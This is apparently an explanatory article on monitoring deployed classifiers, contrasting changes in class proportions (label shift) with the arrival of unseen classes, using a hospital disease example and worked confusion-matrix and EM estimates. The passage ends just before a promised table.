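# Recognising unseen classes and changed class proportions when a deployed model is monitored and adapted

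## How a deployed classifier is monitored and repaired

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort card payments into fraudulent and genuine, or X-rays by diagnosis. It learns from training data, which are examples that people have already labelled with the right class. After release, it classifies deployment data, which mostly come without labels and can differ from the training data in ways that nobody planned for. Two such differences are easy to confuse. The existing classes may become more or less common, or a class may appear that was not in the training data. Both can set off the same alarm, but a repair that suits one can make matters worse if the other has occurred.

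The running example is a hospital that uses a classifier on medical images of patients who have one of two diseases, A or B. The share of patients with each disease varies with the season or with which clinics are sending patients. A third disease, C, may later reach the hospital, and the training data contained no images of it.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged in March 2020. They warn that a classifier built to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones may label a novel condition as normal.

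### Scores, labels and missing answers

For each image, the classifier computes a score for each class, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and outputs the highest-scoring class as its label. To check that label, the hospital needs the true diagnosis, which tends to come after the decision has been made. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that fraud may come to light only through a customer's report or a chargeback, and a loan default only months after the loan. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for the true outcome the blind period. It lasts days to months in fraud and credit, and can last years in clinical settings.

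Some labels never become available because a corrective action prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment, for instance, may never learn whether it was fraud. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists this problem alongside late and missing labels.

The hospital could pay specialists to label a sample of recent images, but that is expensive, so most monitoring relies on the images and the classifier's outputs, which are free. These are poor indicators of accuracy. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) note in *MLDemon* that accuracy can fall with no visible change in the inputs, and that the inputs can change while the model still works well. Kore and colleagues observed the second case. Their classifier's AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks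 patients with a condition above patients without it, stayed roughly flat through the first COVID-19 wave, while a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after some delay.

### Notation

Write x for an input and y for its true class. The class proportions, p(y), are the share of inputs that belongs to each class. The distribution of inputs within a class is p(x|y): what images of disease A look like, in all their variety. Multiplying the two and adding up over the classes gives the distribution of all inputs together:

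p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x|y)

In the hospital the sum has two terms, p(A)p(x|A) + p(B)p(x|B). A classifier's scores are estimates of something else, the probability of each class given the image, p(y|x). Bayes' rule connects it to the rest:

p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

Suppose 70% of patients have disease A and 30% have disease B, and a shadow shows up in 20% of A images and 40% of B images. Then the shadow appears in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26 of all images, and a patient whose image has it has A with probability 0.14 / 0.26, or about 0.54. The better guess is A, even though the shadow is twice as common in B. If the proportions are swapped, the probability of A drops to 0.06 / 0.34, or about 0.18, so the better guess for the same image becomes B, even though each disease looks the same as before.

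Without labels, the hospital can observe only p(x), the left-hand side of the first formula. If B becomes more common, the weights in the sum change, whereas if C arrives, the sum gains a term, p(C)p(x|C). Both usually change p(x), and the hospital has to infer the cause from that change.

Covariate shift and concept shift are two other kinds of change, defined here mainly to set them aside. In covariate shift, the inputs' appearance changes but the correct label for any given input does not, so p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The usual medical example is a new scanner. In concept shift, the correct label itself changes, as when doctors redefine disease A to include milder cases. Most authors define concept shift as a change in p(y|x), which is slightly imprecise because p(y|x) can also change when only the class proportions do, as in the shadow example.

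Concept shift on its own can leave p(x) unchanged, and then no amount of unlabelled data will reveal it. Solozobov injected different kinds of change into a set of about 590,000 transactions. A label-free monitor detected the covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed the concept shift that did not change p(x).

Researchers don't agree on the terms for these changes, and their terms for new classes are especially inconsistent. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of medical imaging, classifies a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift. Solozobov, drawing on an earlier survey, lists the emergence of a novel class among the effects of "prior probability shift", another name for a change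 in class proportions. An engineer looking up how to handle a new disease would get different advice from these last two sources.

### The closed-set assumption

Most classifiers cannot output "none of these" because of their last step, the softmax. The network first gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores are positive and sum to one. Raw scores of 2 for disease A and −1 for disease B become 0.95 and 0.05. Raw scores of −4 and −7 also become 0.95 and 0.05, because the final scores depend only on the difference between the raw scores. An image that fits A well can therefore get the same final scores as an image that fits neither disease but fits A slightly less badly.

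*Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) warns that a classifier that divides the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes can make overconfident errors on inputs from new categories. One remedy is to use the classifier's raw scores directly, because the softmax discards their overall level. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposes using the largest raw score to judge whether an image belongs to a known class.

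The arithmetic depends on the closed-set assumption. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) formally defines this as training and test data coming from the same distribution and sharing one list of classes. That definition is too strict for monitoring, which is needed because distributions change. From here on, "closed-set assumption" means only that every deployment input belongs to some class in the training data, though class proportions may change.

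When disease C arrives, the assumption is false, but the classifier's output format doesn't show this because every C image is labelled A or B. If C resembles B, the number of B labels rises, as it would if B had become more common.

### Four steps from data to repair

A detect-then-adapt pipeline tests incoming data for change and, after an alarm, alters the deployed model or its outputs. Its work can conveniently be divided into four steps, though published frameworks divide it differently. Lu and colleagues use three parts (detection, understanding and adaptation), while Naveed and colleagues use six stages, starting with choosing what to measure.

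The pipeline first collects a window of recent inputs, since a single image carries too little information about a distribution. Choosing the window's size is difficult. When Kore and colleagues simulated a growing share of male patients, they never found a convincing signal with a window of 500 images, but they did with 4,000 once the increase reached 40%. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. A long window also mixes old conditions with new ones.

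Next the pipeline tests for change by comparing the window with reference data from a period when the model was known to work. It computes how likely a difference this large would be if both came from the same distribution, and raises an alarm if that probability falls below a threshold, often 0.05. The test can compare the images or the classifier's scores, and that choice affects which changes it detects.

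An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the third step is to identify what. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, do this without labels. They estimate the new class proportions, resample the reference data to match them, and test again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the alarm to a change in prevalence, the medical term for class proportions. If it persists, something about the images must have changed, and they compare model outputs further to decide whether prevalence changed too. They tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images.

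The last step is repair. The hospital might adjust the scores to new proportions, retrain the model on recent labelled images, add a class for C, or fix a faulty data feed. It might also leave the model unchanged and call a doctor.

### From alarm straight to repair

Many pipelines go from the second step to the fourth. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), research on detecting change and research on adapting to it both assume, usually without saying so, that the response to an alarm is to update the model. For example, DDM, a widely cited detector that Lu and colleagues describe, monitors the classifier's error rate. It starts training a second model when the error rate reaches a warning level, and switches to that model at the alarm level. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes the general pattern as the deployed model resetting itself in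 some capacity. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a group of models votes on whether the data have changed. If enough of them detect a change, the system discards them all and trains replacements on recent data.

Industry practice also seems to give much more attention to noticing problems than to explaining their causes or connecting findings to a repair, judging by the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed. Locating the root cause was the difficulty reported most often, in 31 sources. The evidence on what works is limited, since only nine of the 78 sources that present a method or tool evaluate it in live production.

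Roschewitz and colleagues argue that skipping the diagnosis can do a lot of harm. If the images themselves have changed, adjusting a model for new class proportions may drastically degrade its calibration, meaning the match between its scores and real frequencies. Leest and colleagues measured the effect of a related mistake. They took a model that predicts which customers of a music service will leave, and lowered the recorded customer activity in two ways. In one version customers really were less active, and in the other a broken database join had filled in zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with a standard technique that reweights old labelled customers to resemble the new ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that performance had not changed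 would have been off by only 0.09.

Other results are more favourable to the fixed response of retraining after every alarm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death within two weeks. The team tested a rolling 14-day window of model outputs and updated the model whenever the test raised an alarm, which significantly improved performance during the pandemic in a simulated deployment. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), which argues for diagnosis, compared retraining after every alarm with retraining only after a change in p(y|x). On artificial data where the labelling rule changed, both policies raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. Where only the inputs changed, unnecessary retraining wasted 2,000 labels but did not reduce accuracy, which went from 0.894 to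 0.896. Sadeghian and colleagues expected a policy that could also alert a person or restore the old model to perform best in every setting, but the policies that retrained most did better when retraining took few resources.

All three studies, however, retrain on true labels. With enough of those, a new model can correct for a change that nobody has diagnosed. A pipeline that must repair itself during the blind period has no true labels, so each automatic repair depends on an assumption about what changed. The warning from Roschewitz and colleagues is about this situation, and it seems to deserve more weight there.

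Even a pipeline that diagnoses a change before responding may lack the right diagnosis. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues can attribute a change only to prevalence shift, covariate shift or both, so it would have to classify an influx of disease C as one of these. Oda's monitor distinguishes "real" changes, in p(y|x), from "virtual" ones, in p(x) alone, and has another verdict for data too different to compare. In the hospital example, when B becomes more common, p(y|x) changes for images that could be either disease. The change therefore counts as real and Oda's policy is to retrain, although adjusting the scores to the new proportions would be enough. When C arrives and looks unlike A or B, the older data contain no similar images, so there is no earlier p(y|x) to compare with. Its arrival counts as virtual unless C is so common that old and new data barely overlap. Oda's policy for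 a virtual change is to keep the deployed model, which has no label for C.

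## A known class becoming more common and a new class appearing

The two changes differ in the class's share of the training data. Disease B, which became more common, made up 30% of the training images, while disease C, the new class, made up none.

### Exact definitions

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, define both changes. Number the known classes from 1 to k. Write p_s for the training data and p_t for the deployment data, after the usual terms "source" and "target". Label shift means that the proportions differ while every known class looks the same as before:

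p_t(y) ≠ p_s(y) for at least some classes, and p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y) for every class from 1 to k

Open-set label shift is label shift in which an unseen class may also appear. It requires every known class to have a training share of at least c, for some c > 0. An unseen class, numbered k + 1, has a share of zero in the training data, p_s(k+1) = 0, and a share above zero in the deployment data, p_t(k+1) > 0.

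The condition matters because of how repairs for label shift work. They use the ratio of each class's new share to its old one:

w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y)

The hospital can retrain the classifier with each training image weighted by its class's ratio. Alternatively, it can keep the existing classifier, multiply its scores by the ratios and rescale them to sum to one. If A falls from 70% to 30% of patients and B rises from 30% to 70%, the ratios are 0.43 for A and 2.33 for B. With these weights, a training set of 700 A images and 300 B images counts as 300 and 700. For the patient with the shadow, multiplying the old scores of 0.54 and 0.46 by the ratios and rescaling gives 0.18 for A, the same answer as working it out from scratch. Since no training share is below c, no ratio can exceed 1/c.

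Now suppose instead that C arrives and accounts for 10% of patients, while A and B keep their sizes relative to each other.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Share after B becomes more common | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Ratio to training share | 0.43 | 2.33 | not needed |
| Share after C arrives | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| Ratio to training share | 0.90 | 0.90 | undefined (0.10 / 0) |

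C's ratio grows without limit as its training share shrinks, from 100 at a share of 0.1% to 1,000 at 0.01%. But even an infinite weight would be useless here, because there are no C images to apply it to. The correct weights for A and B make the 1,000 training images equivalent to 630 A images and 270 B images, and no reweighting can supply the missing 100. Adjusting the scores also fails, because the classifier has no score for C to multiply.

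### Why both count as changes in p(y)

If C has its own column, as in the table, both changes are changes in p(y). In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a novel class as appearing when its probability is zero at one time and above zero at a later one. They treat this as a special case of concept drift, a term they use, as Lu and colleagues do, for any change in the joint distribution p(x, y). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) does the same. The term therefore covers both a rise in B and the arrival of C.

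The arrival of C adds a class to the list that a classifier needs, while an increase in B leaves the list as A and B. For a classifier with one output per class, whether the list changes matters more than how large the change is. The classifier still has an output for every patient's disease if B's share of patients rises by forty percentage points and A's falls by the same amount. But it has no output for C, even if only one patient in a thousand has it.

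Some changes in p(y) are neither label shift nor the arrival of a new class. In an example from Webb and colleagues, products a and b each make up half of a factory's output, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then cuts product a's defect rate to 5%. Defective items fall from 10% to 7.5% of output, and product a's share of them falls from a half to a third. The class "defective" has become rarer and also looks different. In the hospital, B might become more common through an outbreak among children, whose X-rays don't look like those of the adults in the training data. The ratios would be finite, but reweighting would still give the wrong result.

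Webb and colleagues use their example to argue that a fixed p(x|y) is too strong a requirement for class drift, their term for a change in p(y|x). That is reasonable in a general classification of changes, but the definition of label shift has to keep this requirement because correction by ratios depends on it. They give "prior probability shift" as another name for class drift, which can mislead because other researchers use that name for a change in p(y).

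### Concept drift and concept evolution

Researchers who study data streams, meaning data that arrive continuously, such as network traffic, call the arrival of a new class "concept evolution" and usually keep "concept drift" for changes in the distribution of the data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) defines concept evolution as growth in the set of labels, which starts with those the model learned before release and expands as novel classes appear in use. A class stops being novel once the model has trained on it.

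*Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams* (Masud, Al-Khateeb and colleagues, 2011) studies classes that appear, disappear for a long time and then return. It counts these recurring classes as a special case of concept evolution and reports that existing techniques wrongly detected them as novel. Oliveira and colleagues explain that a system may forget a class that has no current examples in order to save memory. The system can then mistake that class for a new one when it returns.

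Suppose B disappears every summer and makes up 20% of patients in October. Its share has fallen from 30% in the original training data, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio of October to August is undefined, because B's share in August was zero. Webb and colleagues' formula for a novel class compares two points in time, so read literally it would make B new every October. Garg and colleagues compare deployment data with training data, so for them B remains a known class. The sensible baseline for a monitoring system is the data the deployed model was trained on. If the hospital discards older images and retrains only on recent months, a seasonal disease can become an unseen class.

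Webb and colleagues also discuss recurrence, but they mean the return of an entire distribution, such as the same mix of diseases returning each winter. This can happen without any class disappearing.

In the doctoral thesis *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, Gaudreault (2026) distinguishes a class, the true label, from a concept, the distribution behind it. If the concept behind a known class drifts far enough, a detector may report the class as new, so data that look unfamiliar to a detector may not come from an unseen class.

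### Hard cases

Suppose 3 of the hospital's 10,000 training images show disease C, and C later rises to 6% of patients. Its ratio is 6% divided by 0.03%, or 200. That is finite, so the change is label shift as long as C looks the same as before. But the correction counts the three images as if they were 600, so anything those three patients happened to have in common, such as the same scanner, will count as a sign of the disease. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) instead groups classes with only a few examples among "unknown known classes", the subject of few-shot learning. The threshold c doesn't resolve this disagreement, since it only has to be above zero. A minimum number of examples would probably be a more useful boundary for monitoring, though any particular number would be somewhat arbitrary.

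A rare disease can also be missing from the training data by chance. If 0.01% of patients have it, a random sample of 10,000 images has about a 37% probability of containing none. The disease is then an unseen class for the classifier, even if the hospital has treated it for years.

A known class that vanishes causes less trouble. If B disappears, its ratio is 0 / 0.30 = 0, so the hospital can give the B images no weight. The change is still label shift if A looks the same as before, because Garg and colleagues require a minimum share only in the training data. The classifier keeps its output for B, although no current patient needs it.

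A new subtype of a known class may fit neither definition, depending on how the data are labelled. Webb and colleagues describe a new form of fraud that appears while older forms continue as before. If a bank uses only the labels "fraud" and "genuine", there is no new class, but p(x|fraud) has changed, so neither definition applies. If the bank labels each form of fraud separately, the new form is an unseen class. Malware researchers often have both kinds of label for the same data. In *BODMAS Malware Dataset*, every program is labelled "benign" or "malicious", and the malicious ones are also labelled by family, a group of related programs. A new family is an unseen class for a model that identifies families, but a new subtype of a known class for a model that only separates malicious programs from benign ones.

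Coarse labels can also hide ordinary label shift. Suppose the label "pneumonia" covers a bacterial and a viral type, and the viral type rises from 20% to 80% of pneumonia cases while pneumonia's overall share stays the same. The class's appearance then changes. If the two types had separate labels, the same event would be label shift, with ratios of 4 for the viral type and 0.25 for the bacterial type. Hidden subtypes may be common. When Geng and colleagues plotted images of handwritten characters, some classes, such as the digit 5, formed more than one cluster.

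In the next case, the patients stay the same but doctors replace the label B with B1 and B2. The training data already contain images of both new classes, labelled B, so it makes little sense to call them unseen. Their training shares are zero only until someone relabels those images, after which both have ratios near 1. Strictly speaking, this is concept shift, but the hospital hardly needs a test to detect it because it made the change itself. Webb and colleagues give a contrasting example, a business that predicts which option a visitor to its web page will select. When the business adds an option, that option is a new class because nobody could have selected it before.

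Some inputs, such as a blank image or a knee X-ray sent to a chest model by mistake, belong to no meaningful class. If the training data include an "other" label with examples, these inputs belong to a known class. Geng and colleagues call such examples "known unknown classes" and note that they need not form meaningful groups. A rise in "other" is seldom pure label shift, because this year's stray images are unlikely to resemble last year's. Without an "other" label, these inputs fit the formal definition of an unseen class, because their share was zero and is now positive.

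The usefulness of that description depends on how many such inputs there are and what causes them. Gaudreault reserves novelty detection for cohesive groups of inputs and leaves single odd inputs to outlier detection, so one blank image would not count as a novelty. If a faulty cable blanked 5% of images, they would form a very cohesive group, but the hospital should fix the cable rather than add a class called "blank". Research fields also differ in which of these cases they study. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) report in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that work on open-set recognition usually takes its unseen classes from the same dataset as the known ones, whereas out-of-distribution detection can use a different dataset. The knee X-ray is closer to the inputs that out-of-distribution researchers test.

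Finally, several diseases may appear at once. Garg and colleagues have only one new label, k + 1, so disease C at 8% of patients and disease D at 2% would together form an unseen class at 10%. That is enough to estimate how many patients have a disease outside the training data. But if C falls to 2% a month later and D rises to 8%, the pooled share is still 10%, while the images in the pooled class look quite different. Pooling therefore works for a single comparison with the training data but causes problems over a series of comparisons, because the pooled class has no fixed p(x|y). Conversely, Gaudreault writes that in practice detectors often split one new class into several groups.

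### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Both changes happened together in the Ontario hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied. The typical COVID-19 pattern on an X-ray, cloudy or dense patches in both lungs, was uncommon before March 2020 and then rapidly became more common. Meanwhile, visits for other diseases fell because of public health rules. At times there were so few patients that the researchers had to lengthen their 30-day windows to get 500 images. Their classifier had 14 labels, none of them for COVID-19.

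Whether COVID-19 counts as an unseen class again depends on the labels. The 14 labels included broad findings such as pneumonia and lung opacity, and an image from a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia could correctly receive either or both. COVID-19 would be an unseen class in a list of diagnoses, but in this list of findings it was closer to a new subtype of several known classes. This may partly explain why the classifier's AUROC stayed roughly flat. The researchers used a program to extract the same 14 labels from radiologists' reports and treated them as the correct answers, so the classifier could score well on COVID-19 patients without identifying the disease.

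By November 2020, some hospitals were running models with COVID-19 as a known class. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* followed one of them in live use at 12 US hospitals. In the first week, 139 of 683 X-rays (20.4%) came from patients with confirmed COVID-19. Between January 1 and March 18, 2021, 258 of 5,335 did (4.8%). The share of X-rays from COVID-19 patients was therefore 0.24 times its first-week level, and the share from everyone else was 1.20 times its first-week level. No model could have had COVID-19 in its training data at the start of 2020, but within about a year it was a known class, and reweighting was an option for handling changes in its proportion.

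Some of the drop may come from a change in which patients the researchers counted. The first-week count covers all emergency and inpatient X-rays of adults whose COVID-19 status was negative or unknown, while the later count covers only X-rays that triggered the hospitals' decision-support system.

### New malware families

New classes are far more frequent in malware. The BODMAS collection contains 57,293 malicious programs from 581 families, dating from August 2019 to September 2020. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware from 2013 to 2025, found only 10 families present every year, not counting 2025. In at least one year, each of the others had yet to appear, had died out or was between appearances.

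Even those 10 don't all satisfy the definition of label shift. Several kept stable characteristics over the years, but others changed notably, with an especially large jump in the umpay family. A correction that assumes p(x|y) is fixed would be unsafe for the families that changed, even in a year when no new families appeared.

*AndroTruth* (2025), another collection of Android malware, tests models separately on later samples from known families and on samples from new families. Models did substantially worse on the known families than in a test that mixed old and new samples at random, which suggests that performance declines over time even without new classes. A model called Meta-MAMC tended to assign programs from the new families to a small set of known ones. The dominant-family ratio, roughly the share of predictions that went to the most-predicted family, was between 23.65% and 32.99%.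 Someone monitoring only the model's output could easily conclude that a known family had become more common.

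## How correcting for class proportions goes wrong when a class is unseen

The two standard corrections for label shift estimate the new class proportions from a classifier's output and then adjust its scores to match them. Both rely on the closed-set assumption, so if disease C has appeared, its images count towards A or B. The adjustment can then change the diagnoses of patients who have A or B, including some that were correct.

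### Estimating proportions from predicted labels

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it labels about 0.1% of new patients positive, and then in January it labels 5% positive. The true rate may differ from 5%, because the classifier misses some cases and raises false alarms on others. But a hospital that knows how often the classifier makes each mistake can calculate the true rate.

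The mistake rates come from a confusion matrix, a table giving, for each true class, how often the classifier predicts each class. The hospital computes it from labelled images that it kept out of training. Suppose that half the training images show A and half show B, and that the classifier labels 90% of A images and 20% of B images as A. Under label shift, both diseases look the same as before, so these rates still hold for new patients. If a is A's new share of patients, then

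share of images labelled A = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

With the training proportions, this comes to 55%. If the classifier labels 63% of recent images as A, the hospital solves 0.63 = 0.2 + 0.7a and gets a = 0.614, so A now accounts for 61.4% of patients.

With k classes there are k equations of this kind. Write q for the list of predicted shares, M for the confusion matrix with one column per true class, and α for the unknown proportions:

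q = Mα, so α = M⁻¹q

Lipton and colleagues call this Black Box Shift Estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Epidemiologists had used a forerunner in 1966. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true proportions as data accumulate, if the change is label shift and the matrix has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if the classifier can't tell some classes apart. The proof also needs the closed-set assumption, which disease C violates.

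### Estimating proportions from scores

A predicted label discards how sure the classifier was. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's scores instead. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimation when some relevant information is hidden, here the true classes.

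EM takes the training proportions as its first guess. It then corrects each image's scores for the current guess, using the ratio of each class's guessed share to its training share, w(y):

corrected score for y = w(y) × original score for y / Σ_j [w(j) × original score for j]

The average of the corrected scores over all the new images becomes the next guess. The two steps repeat, always starting from the original scores, until the guess stops changing. In the first round every ratio is 1, so the second guess is the average of the original scores. If that average is higher for A than A's training share, the next round raises every A score a little, which raises the average again. The increase gets smaller with each round.

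The procedure looks for the class proportions that make the new images most probable. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that this probability has no lower local maximum where EM could get stuck.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then compared EM with the confusion-matrix method. When the first class's true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the network's scores with EM's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true proportions.

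EM needs calibrated scores, meaning scores that match real frequencies, but neural networks are often overconfident. Alexandari and colleagues first recalibrate the scores on held-out labelled data, with a separate adjustment for each class. EM then outperformed confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal images. They write that if a class had a training share of zero, they "would simply exclude that class from the optimization". Excluding the class avoids dividing by zero, but its images stay in the deployment data and still enter every average.

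### From new proportions to new diagnoses

Once the hospital has an estimate from either method, it makes the output correction by applying the score formula one last time, with the final ratios. If A's share has risen from 50% to 61.4%, the ratios are 1.23 for A and 0.77 for B. For an image scored 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, multiplying by these ratios gives 0.49 and 0.46, and rescaling gives 0.515 and 0.485, so its label changes from B to A. The score an image needs to be labelled A falls from 0.5 to 0.386. The correction improves the labels if A really has become more common.

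Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting the training images by the ratios. Alexandari and colleagues prefer to correct the outputs, partly because weighting works less well than expected with deep neural networks. Both methods use the same ratios, so the choice between them makes little difference to the problem caused by an unseen class.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved the estimates and measured their uncertainty. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats the confusion matrix itself as uncertain and reports a range for each proportion. It also links similar classes, such as cars and buses, so that estimates for rare classes can use information from similar ones.

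In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) use a kind of smoothed histogram to model how the whole list of scores is distributed within each class. They compared six methods on 42 datasets with simulated label shift, ranking them by estimation error. Their method had an average rank of 1.9, against 2.5 for EM and 4.1 for the confusion-matrix method. They state that the method relies strongly on the label-shift assumptions.

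Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start with the images that have the most confident labels, then add the others one at a time, updating the estimated class proportions after each. This method needs a weaker form of calibration than EM does and gave better estimates on the two image collections they tried. It seems poorly suited to new classes, though, because any C images that the classifier confidently labels as A enter the starting set as correct examples of A.

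### When disease C arrives

Now suppose that A and B are still equally common but C has appeared. The hospital's patients are 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, and the classifier labels 95% of C images as A. The share of images it labels A is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.63

This is the same 63% as before, so the equation again gives 61.4% for A. The true figure is 40% of all patients, or 50% of those with a known disease. The correct ratios would be 0.8 for both A and B, which would leave the scores unchanged after rescaling. With the estimated ratios, the label of the image that scored 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B changes from B to A, although B is still the better guess if the patient has a known disease. The same happens to every image with an A score between 0.386 and 0.5.

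Because the equation has no term for C, it counts C images as the combination of A and B that would produce the same labels. Each C patient counts as (0.95 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.07 patients with A, and therefore as −0.07 patients with B.

Reporting an interval doesn't help much. With 5,000 recent images and a precisely known confusion matrix, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 59.5% to 63.3% for A's share, and more images would narrow it around the wrong value.

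There is also a silent variant. Suppose the classifier labels 55% of C images as A instead of 95%:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.55

The share labelled A is the same as in training. The equation therefore returns 50% for A, both ratios are 1, and a batch test on the predicted labels has no change to detect. The correction does no harm, because each C patient counts as half a patient with A and half with B. But the classifier now misdiagnoses all the C patients, who are a fifth of the total, so its accuracy has fallen from 85% to 68%.

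Lipton and colleagues note that correcting when no shift has occurred might damage the classifier, so they propose correcting only when a shift is likely. This rule is sensible if label shift is the only possible change. Here it leads to a harmful correction when C looks like A, and to no response in the silent variant.

### Why predicted labels hide the error

The confusion-matrix equation gives almost no sign that a class is missing, whereas a statistical model that leaves out something important often fits the data badly. If the matrix M has an inverse, the equation has a solution, M⁻¹q, for any predicted shares q, including shares that come partly from C. There are as many unknowns as equations, so no equation is left over to check the solution. The solution also always sums to one, because every image gets exactly one label, which makes the predicted shares and each column of M sum to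 one.

The only possible sign of trouble is a negative estimated proportion. In the example, B's estimated share turns negative when the classifier labels more than 90% of images as A, because it would label only 90% as A even if every patient belonged to class A. If it labels 95% of C images as A, this happens only when C makes up more than 87.5% of all patients. If it labelled from 20% to 90% of C images as A, no amount of C would produce a negative share.

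Lipton and colleagues note that sampling error can also produce negative values for classes that are rare in the new data, where a small error is enough to push an estimate below zero. They set negative weights to zero because a negative weight would train the classifier to make mistakes on that class. Alexandari and colleagues do the same in their comparison. This is reasonable for retraining, but a monitoring system should record the negative value before setting it to zero.

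### What the full scores can reveal

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows that the confusion-matrix method and EM both estimate class proportions by matching distributions. Under label shift, anything computed from an image has a fixed distribution within each class, so we can compute a summary of each image and find the class proportions that reproduce the summary's observed distribution. The confusion-matrix method uses the predicted label, while EM uses the scores. A more detailed summary gives more numbers to match without adding unknowns, and a new class may then produce a pattern that no mixture of known classes can.

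Suppose the hospital sorts images into four groups by score and counts the classifier as confident when the higher of its two scores is at least 0.85. The table continues the silent variant, with C images on which the classifier is never confident.

| Score group | A images | B images | Training mix (half A, half B) | C images | Deployment with 20% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, labelled A | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 0% | 30% |
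| Unsure, labelled A | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 55% | 25% |
| Unsure, labelled B | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 45% | 19% |
| Confident, labelled B | 5% | 60% | 32.5% | 0% | 26% |

The first two rows add up to 55% in both mixes, so the labels show no change. But the share of images with unsure scores has risen from 30% to 44%. That share is 25% for A and 35% for B, so no mixture of the two could exceed 35%. Sampling error would be unlikely to explain the excess, even with only 500 images.

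Running EM doesn't reveal this misfit. If each image gets its group's average calibrated score, EM converges to 46% for A, and the hospital would have to compare the fitted mixture with the observed groups to discover that the mixture predicts unsure scores for only 30% of images. Saerens and colleagues supply a statistical test, but it checks whether the new proportions fit better than the old ones, and both can fit badly.

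The classifier's scores can also fail to reveal the unseen class. In the earlier case, where the classifier labels 95% of C images as A, suppose that 75% of C images get confident A scores, 20% get unsure A scores and 5% get unsure B scores. The deployment images are then 45% confident A, 18% unsure A, 11% unsure B and 26% confident B. EM's estimate of the proportion of A starts at 50%, rises to 56.5%, 59.3% and 60.5%, and ends near 61.5%. A mixture of A and B with 61.5% A would give 45.0%, 18.1%, 10.8% and 26.2% in the four groups. This matches the deployment images almost perfectly, even though the estimate is as wrong as the one from predicted labels.

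The hospital could also compare the images directly. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training images by the estimated ratios and testing whether they then resemble the deployment images. If C looks different from A and B, the two sets should differ by more than sampling error, because the training set contains nothing like C, however it is weighted. This check could detect C when the classifier's scores don't, because a classifier trained to separate A from B may ignore features that distinguish C. But Lipton and colleagues warn that comparing high-dimensional data such as images is much harder than comparing predictions, so the check could easily miss a small number of C images.

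### Is a rare unseen class harmless?

A 20% share may be extreme for a new disease, and a rarer one might barely affect the estimates. The table therefore varies C's share while keeping A and B equally common, with 95% of C images labelled A. The accuracy column is for the uncorrected classifier, which scores 85% when C is absent.

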